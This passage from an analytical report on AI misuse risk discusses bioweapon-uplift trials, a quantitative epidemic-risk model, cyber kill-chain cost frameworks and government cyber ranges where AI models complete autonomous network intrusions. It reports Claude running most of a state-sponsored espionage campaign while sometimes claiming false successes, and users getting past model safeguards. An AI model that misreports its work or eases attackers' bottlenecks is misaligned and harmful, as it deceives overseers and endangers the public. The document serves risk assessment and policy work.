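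Many of the 56, however, had also requested wrong components. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a workable plan. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. The models had often given wrong advice about these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written requests.

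If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would have been 32% of the whole group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate (author's arithmetic) is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better at practical work. They would still have had to produce the virus, too. Even so, a model with better answers could turn a null result at one bottleneck into a substantial gain, even if it taught nobody any practical skill.

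### Stand-in tasks and volunteers

A harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one if both are hard for the same reasons. This is difficult to check, because nobody will run the dangerous version for comparison. Even the difficulty of the harmless version is hard to predict. Hong and colleagues overestimated how many people would finish, and after the study they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because of limits in the supplies they had provided. They did this before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have deliberately favoured either one.

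In some ways the trial was easier than a real project. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so they didn't have to raise money, buy anything or keep the work secret. They also did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next, so they avoided the problem of integration that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises. And they had to pass some tasks before starting others, so they found out whether their work had succeeded, which Aum Shinrikyo apparently did not.

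The trial was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask another person for technical help, study the tasks between sessions or continue after eight weeks. All these conditions applied to both groups, so they don't bias the comparison in an obvious direction, but they limit which kinds of uplift the trial could detect. For example, a model's skill at finding suppliers or managing a team would not have helped its users in the trial.

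Volunteers and attackers also differ in motivation. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. A committed attacker might persist much longer, or might work badly out of fear of being caught. More persistence would probably raise success rates both with and without a model. It would change the uplift only if persistent people gained more or less from the model than others.

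Skill in using the models matters more directly. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. METR points out that a trial measures the model's ability and the user's skill together, so it may underestimate what people could do with more skill or better software built around the model. This is plausible, but the trial offers little support for it, because people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That comparison was imprecise too, and people may have turned to the models more when they were struggling.

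Whether the models refuse requests changes what a trial measures. A trial that uses the public version of a model, as RAND's did, measures the uplift from the product and its safeguards together. A trial that uses models without safety filters, as the laboratory trial did, measures something closer to what an attacker could gain if the safeguards failed. Both are useful, but a difference between their results might come entirely from the safeguards. The safeguards on 2025 models may have made little difference for many users, since Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their participants who had models had little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

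### Later models, other users and more time

METR counts four leading AI models released while the laboratory trial was running, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of them. As of early November 2026, no laboratory trial with 2026 models was known. The indirect evidence is mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues show that newer models have stopped making some of the errors that held novices back, while Reilly and colleagues show that even the best agents usually choose the wrong next experiment. Citing the null result as evidence about current models assumes that newer models' improvements don't matter at the bottleneck, which looks doubtful for assembling DNA.

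The result is also weak evidence about people with some training. They could ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes, so they might gain more from it, but they also need less help. Anthropic's tests of biologists with doctorates suggest that the benefit of training can outweigh the lower need for help when the task is to write a plan, but the Los Alamos pilot and the larger trial both used novices. METR expects trials with experts to be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

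More time could have widened or narrowed the gap between the groups. The participants with models had got further on average when the trial ended, so more of them might have finished with another eight weeks. They might equally have stayed stuck at the same points while the internet group caught up. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by running a longer trial and recording when people stop making progress as well as how many finish.

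Such trials are slow but not especially expensive. According to METR, the laboratory trial took a team of four over a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model is straightforward. METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. If higher scores on a question set repeatedly went with more success in the laboratory, analysts would have more reason to rely on those scores between trials.

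## How is a test result turned into an estimate of risk?

A trial can show that a tool gets more people past a step. To work out how that changes the risk, an analyst must also estimate how many people would try, what else would stop them and how much harm a success would cause. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described research on AI and biological risk as new and often speculative or limited in its methods. In 2025 Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, did the whole calculation for one threat model. The main estimate is that AI able to pass two specified tests would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%.

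Righetti defines a lone attacker as anyone who works alone or in a group of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means a contagious disease that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. The threat model is narrow, so the total risk from the same AI system could be higher than the estimate.

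### Three barriers and a test for each

Righetti identifies three barriers to such an attack: discovering a virus that could cause an epidemic, having the laboratory skill to make it, and planning the operation. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single barrier stops every attempt, so the report estimates what would happen if AI lowered several of them together. For each barrier, Righetti describes a test result that would be cause for concern:

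- laboratory skill: in a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months by ten percentage points
- operational planning: graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.5 for internet-only teams in an earlier RAND study
- discovery: most members of an expert panel think that a design produced by a test team would probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19

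The rise to 1.0% assumes two hypothetical results, for laboratory skill and planning, and leaves out the discovery result. For comparison, the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no gain on its core tasks, and the top of its 95% interval was a gain of about seven points.

### Six parameters

Righetti's model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough money to try. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also complete the operational steps. R is the chance that such a person would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release causes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for other science graduates and for everyone else. An arrow in the table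 marks a value that changes when AI passes the two tests.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would get past the operational steps | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R: would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

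E is 20% and D is 2.5 million for all three groups, with or without AI.

The evidence is strongest for A, which is estimated from records of degrees and wealth, and for D, which is estimated from natural pandemics. The evidence for L is much weaker. Twelve experts in an earlier study gave highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance of success, while a later survey implied about 11% for biology PhDs. Righetti settled on 20%.

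L also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of those who spend a month on such a project, 32% would still be working on it after three months, 16% after six and 8% after a year. In the survey, the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. On these figures, most of the graduates who could succeed today are among the few who would persist for at least a year. To raise the whole group's success rate by much, AI would have to enable people who give up after three to six months to succeed within that time.

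For O, Righetti looked for comparable events. Only two of 32 known plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target, but 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. Righetti then raised the estimate for attackers who had got past the laboratory step, since they are probably more capable than average. The report is inconsistent about the result. Its summary labels O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. For people without a biology PhD, the figure is 33% in the summary, 26% in the main tables and 50% in the text. Using 26% would put the increase from AI at about seven times, and using 50% would put it at about ten, so the inconsistency affects the estimated increase less than the estimated number of capable people.

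R is the hardest to estimate. Past cases in which someone might have used a contagious disease if they had been able to suggest that about one science graduate in 100 million would try in a given year. Presidential assassination plots suggest one in ten million. Some survey answers were as high as one in 10,000, which made Righetti suspect that people had misread the question. Public records are also incomplete. They show about one American incident involving the poison ricin every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

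### Medians do not have to multiply

Righetti gave each parameter a range instead of a single value. A computer drew a random value from each range, combined the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The published figures are the medians of the results, and the ranges in brackets contain the middle 90%.

| | Without AI | AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out the attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
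| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because almost all the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely than biology PhDs to try.

Multiplying the parameter values by hand gives different answers. Without AI, the chance of an epidemic comes out at 0.17% and deaths at about 4,300 a year. With AI, the figures are 1.4% and about 34,000. Rounding explains some of the difference, but even with unrounded values, the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose two independent numbers are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9. Each has a median of 2, so the medians multiply to 4, but the nine equally likely products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 9,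 9, 18, 18 and 81, which have a median of 9. The averages do multiply in this case, since each number averages 4 and the products average 16.

The figure for D seems to be an average, while the published results are medians. Righetti gives D a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths. In a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve Righetti uses for most parameters, that range has a median of one million and an average of about 2.7 million. Multiplying the median chance of 0.15% by one million deaths gives 1,500 deaths a year, which is much closer to the published 2,000.

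The difference matters to anyone weighing the cost of safeguards, because "expected deaths" normally means an average. If the simulated deaths follow a similar curve, they average about 9,000 a year without AI, roughly four times the published median, and the average with AI would also be about four times its median. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at $8.75 million each, or about $100 billion in total, but an estimate based on averages would be several times higher.

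### Where the sevenfold rise comes from

A ten-point gain in a trial accounts for less than half of the rise. Righetti also assumes that AI good enough to help science graduates would help everyone else, and that more people would try once they knew their chances had improved. The next table applies these changes one at a time to the rounded parameter values, so it starts at 0.17% and ends at 1.4%.

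| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Biology PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.81% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.4% |

The trial result alone roughly triples the risk. The other changes are reasonable guesses, but the trial would not have measured them.

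The table leaves out help with planning because Righetti left O unchanged. AI would make the operational steps easier but would also bring less capable people to them, and Righetti assumed that these two effects roughly cancel. That may be right, but it means passing the planning test does not separately change the estimate. If a model passed only the laboratory test, its users might succeed less often than the table suggests, because they would reach the operational steps without help with planning.

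Entering the trial result directly as a ten-point rise in L probably also overstates the tool's effect. All the participants would have three months, but L covers everyone who starts, and Righetti estimates that only about a third of real attackers would last that long. If only that third gained ten points, L would rise by about three points and the chance of an epidemic would rise to 0.30% instead of 0.57%. But attackers who persisted for longer might gain more than ten points, and early progress might persuade others not to give up.

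The trial itself would leave much uncertainty. Righetti specifies 100 participants. If half had AI, and 11% of that half succeeded compared with 1% of the others, the 95% interval for the gain would run from roughly 1 to 19 percentage points. For science graduates alone, those limits correspond to yearly chances of 0.2% and 0.9%.

Righetti also examined how the parameters interact. When only science graduates' laboratory success rose to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only their willingness to try rose to one in a million, the figure stayed below 33,000. When both rose, it exceeded 100,000. An analyst who studies the two effects separately could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

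Righetti assumes that passing the discovery test as well would raise E from 20% to 30% and D from 2.5 million to 10 million. It would not increase the number of capable people. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises only from 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to about 50,000. This is the second kind of uplift that Sandbrink described, in which each success becomes more harmful.

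### What the reviewers thought

Eleven people reviewed the estimates in March and April 2025. Six were subject experts, whom Righetti chose partly for their differing views, and five were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Righetti asked each of them to spend about five hours on their own estimates. They could override the model's output with an overall judgement and revise their answers after seeing everyone else's.

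| | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 7 | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| All reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 6 | 2,000 → 8,000 |
| Subject experts only | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) | 3 | 5,000 → 7,000 |

Righetti and the full group of reviewers agree that the chance of an epidemic would rise six- or sevenfold with AI. They are far less sure of the absolute chance. For the chance without AI, the top of Righetti's range is 70 times the bottom, and the top of the reviewers' range is 100 times the bottom.

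Much of the uncertainty affects the estimates with and without AI equally, so it cancels out of their ratio. If a release had a 10% chance of causing an epidemic instead of 20%, for example, both of Righetti's figures would halve and their ratio would stay the same. The overlap between the two ranges therefore doesn't mean that AI might reduce the risk.

But the ratio is less certain than the close agreement suggests. On the rounded figures, biology PhDs account for about 70% of attacks without AI, and AI only doubles their success in the laboratory. If they were ten times as likely to try as Righetti assumes, AI would multiply the total risk by about three. If they were a tenth as likely, it would multiply it by about 18. Both values are within Righetti's range for R. The reviewers also disagreed about whether technical training makes people more or less likely to turn to terrorism, with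 four saying less and two saying more.

The subject experts' threefold rise should carry some weight because they know the field best, though there were only six of them. Their ratio may be lower because three reviewers declined to assume that AI would make people more willing to try. Without that assumption, the rounded figures give a rise of just under fivefold. The experts' median for expected deaths rose even less, from 5,000 to 7,000, although AI that passes only these two tests would not make an epidemic deadlier. The two increases differ partly because the ratio between two medians can differ from the ratio a typical reviewer had in mind.

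The reviewers had also read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which probably pulled their answers towards Righetti's. Without the draft, their answers would have been more independent but based on less evidence.

### A larger survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

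The fivefold rise is similar to Righetti's, but the two studies measured different things. The survey set a higher minimum number of deaths, which should lower its estimate, but it also counted accidents and attacks by larger groups, which should raise it. The studies are also not independent, because Righetti worked on both, used the survey's answers as evidence for several parameters, and recruited the five superforecasters from among its participants. Righetti reports arriving at 0.15% without knowing the survey's overall estimate of 0.3%.

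In another scenario, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. Surprisingly, this is lower than the 1.5% for a high score on a written test, which is only indirect evidence that anyone could do the work. The experts may have taken the high score as a sign of wider abilities, or the difference may be noise. It would be unwise to treat either figure as precise.

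The experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. In the scenario with half of all non-experts, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

Most participants expected AI to match the best team of virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts' answers are taken literally, their median risk estimate for 2028 should then have risen to 1.5%. But an expert who learned that AI had passed the test years early might reasonably conclude that the test was a worse guide to danger than it had seemed. Researchers would have to survey the experts again to find out how their estimates changed.

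### Forecasts that nobody can check

One objection to these figures is that nobody will be able to tell whether they were right. The probability of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is 98.5% if the yearly chance is 0.15%, and about 90% if it is 1.0%, so a decade without one would hardly favour either estimate. Even a century without one would favour the lower estimate by only about 2.4 to one. Because there are so few past attacks to check estimates against, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends training experts to judge their own confidence accurately and using a structured process to draw out their disagreements. Training can correct general overconfidence, but it can't show that a particular estimate of R is right.

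Other sources of estimates have the same difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes subject experts as the most valid source but a scarce one, and discusses forecasters and AI-simulated experts as possible substitutes. Some studies have found that simulated experts give estimates close to those of human experts. But different groups of human experts disagree, so matching one group doesn't show that a simulation is accurate.

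The best reply to the objection is that people who set safety rules have to assume something about the risk anyway, and a model makes their assumptions visible. If one expert calls the danger "serious" and another calls it "exaggerated", they may agree about laboratory skill and disagree only about how many people would try. When the model has separate parameters, both experts can enter their own figures and see which ones change the answer, as Downes and Hobbs suggested for nuclear terrorism. Righetti published the model as an online calculator for this purpose.

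Even when the parameters are separated, people may estimate them badly. One of Righetti's reviewers found laboratory and operational success too closely linked to estimate separately. Righetti also warned the reviewers that they could underestimate the risk by treating the steps as independent. He also asked them for an overall judgement, which let them correct for this, but a judgement made straight after seeing the model's output is not much of an independent check.

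*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a more general version of the approach. Analysts link each parameter to a test of AI models, and experts estimate the parameter's value at several levels of performance. An analyst could then estimate the risk for any new model, including one that produced a gain of four or 20 points instead of ten. The link between test and parameter would still depend on judgement, but researchers could see whether experts expected the risk to rise steadily or to jump at a certain level of performance.

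Researchers can test some of the parameters but not the final figure. Laboratory trials provide direct evidence about L, and authorised attempts to get past existing controls could improve the estimate of O. Trials of AI models will do little to narrow the range of estimates for R, which accounts for much of the uncertainty about the level of risk. Government agencies that know about foiled and abandoned plots are better placed to do that.

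## How does the method work for cyberattacks?

Attackers break into computer systems every day, so analysts have far more cases to study than they do for biological weapons. They also have ready-made lists of the steps in an attack, such as the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which has seven. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious software (weaponisation), gets it to the target (delivery), uses a flaw to run it (exploitation), secures lasting access to the system (installation), sets up a channel for controlling it (command and control), and finally steals, alters or destroys something (actions on objectives).

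MITRE ATT&CK is more detailed. It has 14 tactics, which are goals such as gaining initial access, and lists the techniques that real attackers have used to achieve each one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers often draw on both lists when they write threat models.

### A basket of attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their 2025 framework on the same two lists. They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. Using these and other incident records, they chose seven typical kinds of attack: deceptive messages (phishing), malicious software, floods of traffic that knock a service offline, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through unreported flaws.

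The 12,000 records are better evidence of what attackers wanted from AI than of what they gained, because a request for help doesn't show that the answer was useful. One main source was Google's log of how known hacking groups used its Gemini models, so groups that preferred another company's model may be missing.

Rodriguez and colleagues favoured kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. They compare their selection to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, but a basket filled with goods whose prices were about to fall would give the wrong inflation rate. Suppose all kinds of attack cost the same, and AI halves the cost of half of them and doesn't affect the rest. The average cost falls by a quarter, but the average for the affected kinds alone falls by half. The selection therefore suits monitoring, since changes should appear early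 in these kinds of attack, but it would probably overstate the average uplift across all cyberattacks.

### Rating the steps by cost

To find the bottlenecks, the researchers studied detailed reconstructions of real intrusions and then surveyed ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen damaging attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage and the WannaCry ransomware. For each step of an attack, the experts estimated how many days and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat that step without AI. The researchers priced the days at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted a step as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

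| Step | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponisation | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |

The 10% rule makes it easy for a step to count as a bottleneck. If all seven steps cost the same, each would make up about 14% of the total and all seven would be bottlenecks. A single case can also change the averages a lot. The last step cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020.

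Easing a bottleneck has a different effect here because the total cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its steps, whereas the amateurs' chance of success is the product of their chances at each step. In the amateurs' project, a tool that perfected production could make success twenty times as likely. In an attack with the average costs above, a tool that made weaponisation free would cut the total cost by 36%, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. To cut the total cost to a tenth, AI would have to remove the entire cost of the five most expensive steps.

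Cost is a reasonable measure when attackers can simply try again. If a step works one time in twenty and each try costs $10, getting past it costs $200 on average. But the experts estimated costs for someone who already had the skills. A step that takes a Google expert two days may be impossible for a beginner at any price, and the step's share of the total cost would not reflect that. The thirteen attacks were also chosen for their impact, so the survey contains little evidence about the steps where ordinary attacks fail.

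### Testing a model on the bottlenecks

The researchers then took 50 challenges from a private collection, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each challenge tested at least one skill that mattered at a bottleneck, and the model could issue up to 30 commands. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in December 2024, solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying variations of a generic approach that had already failed.

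Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities by themselves. That was a fair reading of the results, but other models have long since overtaken the one it describes.

The scores for separate skills still help illustrate the method. Gemini solved 40% of the challenges about staying hidden and only about 6% of those about exploiting software flaws. Staying hidden matters mainly during installation and command and control, which together account for less than a tenth of the average cost, so help with those steps would hardly matter on cost alone. But it may still decide whether an attack succeeds, because a defender who notices the attacker can stop the whole attack. Rodriguez and colleagues criticise other tests for neglecting this part of an attack,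 but their own cost ratings would give it little weight.

In the last part of the framework, analysts combine the test results into a score for how much a model changes the resources an attacker needs. The inputs include how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. Analysts must use judgement to estimate an attacker's savings from these inputs, because a solve rate of 11 in 50 doesn't show how many days of work a real attacker would save.

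### From costs to expected losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the harm itself. Their group, led by the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine scenarios, from amateurs sending deceptive emails to espionage by the most capable states. The basic equation resembles Righetti's:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

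The method uses the product rule to calculate the chance of success, with the relevant ATT&CK tactics as the steps. This fits real attacks only roughly, because an attacker may skip a tactic, return to it several times or take the tactics in a different order. An expert has to account for all of that in one number.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses without AI, mostly using data from before attackers widely used it. They then linked each factor to a model's performance on one of two sets of hacking tasks. Access to the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so an analyst who looked only at the chance of success would have missed much of it.

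Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required about 50 estimates from each expert. A language model playing five imaginary experts gave the estimates for the other eight scenarios. In the scenario that had both, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if all three quantities in the equation were 70% lower, the expected loss would be about 37 times lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger.

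The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, are hard to interpret. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which may be true. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones. Suppose an attack usually costs its victim $1 million but has a one in ten chance of costing $41 million, for an average of $5 million. An estimator who thinks AI makes the typical attack slightly worse might answer "about $1.2 million" and overlook the rare disaster, which would cut the average by about three-quarters. Some of the apparent fall in risk could come from narrowing the ranges in this way.

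The largest increase was in the scenario with deceptive emails, although neither set of tasks tests whether a model can deceive anyone. The estimate therefore depends on the simulated experts' beliefs about models' writing rather than a measurement of it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and offer their models mainly as a way to find where experts disagree. They also left out any improvement in defences and assumed that attackers could get around a model's safeguards.

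### Does AI have to help with every limiting step?

The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* starts with a different question: if criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind every week, why not 2,000? One possible reason is a rate-limiting step, meaning a step that gets much harder the more often attackers do it, such as finding another company with a weakness they can use. Another is that a rise in attacks provokes a response, such as a police crackdown, that pushes the number back down.

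The institute concludes from this that an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, no strong response holds the number of attacks down, and defenders don't gain as much from the same advance. The institute does not claim that the rate will rise *only* if these conditions hold. That stronger claim is worth testing because, if it were true, an analyst could dismiss any tool that didn't help with every rate-limiting step.

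Suppose a gang has 1,000 working hours a month and spends ten hours choosing each target and ten hours breaking in. It can carry out 50 attacks a month. A tool that halves the time needed to choose a target cuts each attack to 15 hours, which allows about 67 attacks. The tool speeds up only one of two equally long steps, but the number of attacks still rises by a third because the gang can spend saved hours on the other step.

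Now suppose that different people do the two jobs and cannot swap. One can find 100 targets a month, and the other can break into 50. A tool that helps with finding targets doesn't increase the number of attacks, so the stronger claim holds. A tool that makes break-ins ten times faster raises the number of attacks only to 100 a month, because targets then run out. So even when AI eases the current limit, the size of the increase depends on how much higher the next limit is.

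Real criminals are probably somewhere between the two cases. Murray and colleagues describe specialists who break into networks and sell the access to others, so a gang that saves money on one step can spend it on another. A tool could also increase the danger without increasing the number of attacks, by making each break-in more likely to work.

The institute applies the idea sensibly in its own forecasts. It expects AI to cause only a small rise in attacks that flood large networks with traffic, because AI does little to increase the number of easily hijacked machines or profitable, unprotected victims. It expects more growth in scams that involve long conversations with many victims, since AI agents can do that work. Checking these forecasts would require counting attempts, including failures, but attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet too.

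The institute also criticises the DeepMind framework for leaving out "softer" skills such as money laundering. The kill chain ends inside the victim's network, but a thief still has to collect the money without being caught. For some attackers, the bottleneck could be an operational step that a test of hacking skill doesn't cover.

### When models began to finish the chain

These analyses mostly treat AI as help with particular steps. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described something closer to a division of labour between people and AI. The company said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, including studying the targets, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data.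 People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to breaking in and what to take.

If people really did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The actual gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes claimed false successes, so people had to check its work. The percentages are Anthropic's own, and they measure the volume of work rather than its difficulty, so the few decisions left to people may have been the ones that mattered most.

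The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how far models get through a cyberattack without human help. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, which show how far an unsuccessful attempt got.

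In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on this range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
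| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |

Testing the whole chain avoids much of the guesswork in earlier methods. Evaluators don't have to estimate the chance of success at each step, decide whether the steps are independent or multiply the chances together, because the cyber range directly measures the chance of completing the whole chain. The test also captures the integration problem that Ouagrham-Gormley described in weapons programmes, since the model has to use what it gained at one step in the next.

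The product rule helps to explain how quickly such results can change. If the 32 steps were equally hard, a success rate of 30% would mean a 96.3% chance at each step, and a success rate of 60% would mean 98.4%. An improvement of two percentage points per step is therefore enough to double the number of complete attacks. (With only ten attempts by each version, the difference between three and six successes could also be luck.)

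In practice, some steps are harder than others, and failed attempts can be misleading about which step is the bottleneck. The April model failed on Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial plant, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. It never reached the industrial systems, so its failure doesn't show whether AI can handle them. AISI also points out that a model may stop at a step because it lacks the skill for it or because it cannot keep a long plan going. Training on that skill would help only in the first case.

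Other researchers found less consistent performance. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) reports that leading systems could complete some realistic attacks, but their results varied between runs and they often failed in the long series of steps after the first break-in. They also fell for decoys and left traces that would alert a defender. *RangeFactory* (August 2026) tested agents on 1,148 simulated networks and found that they were much better at breaking into the first machine than at working through a series of them. Both results suggest that the bottleneck for many AI agents had moved from breaking in to continuing the attack undetected.

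AISI's two ranges could not test the second part of that because they had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The ranges also began after the attacker had already gained access to the network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks under those conditions.

### A network with no planted route

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra in its highest risk category for cyber capability.

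Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the salary in the DeepMind survey, and assuming 2,000 working hours a year, $168 would pay a human expert for about 40 minutes.

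Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol's results is too large to be luck. When an attack is a chain of steps, steady progress on each step can produce a jump like this in overall success. In Olvera's example, a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps gave less than a 1% chance of overall success. At 80% per step the overall chance would be 21%, and at 95% it would be 70%. Someone who monitored only complete attacks would see almost no successes until shortly before a model became reliable, which is a good reason to keep recording the milestones.

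The test was still easier than many real attacks. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The range was a small network with no real users. Its machines had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the range may be more secure than many real company networks.

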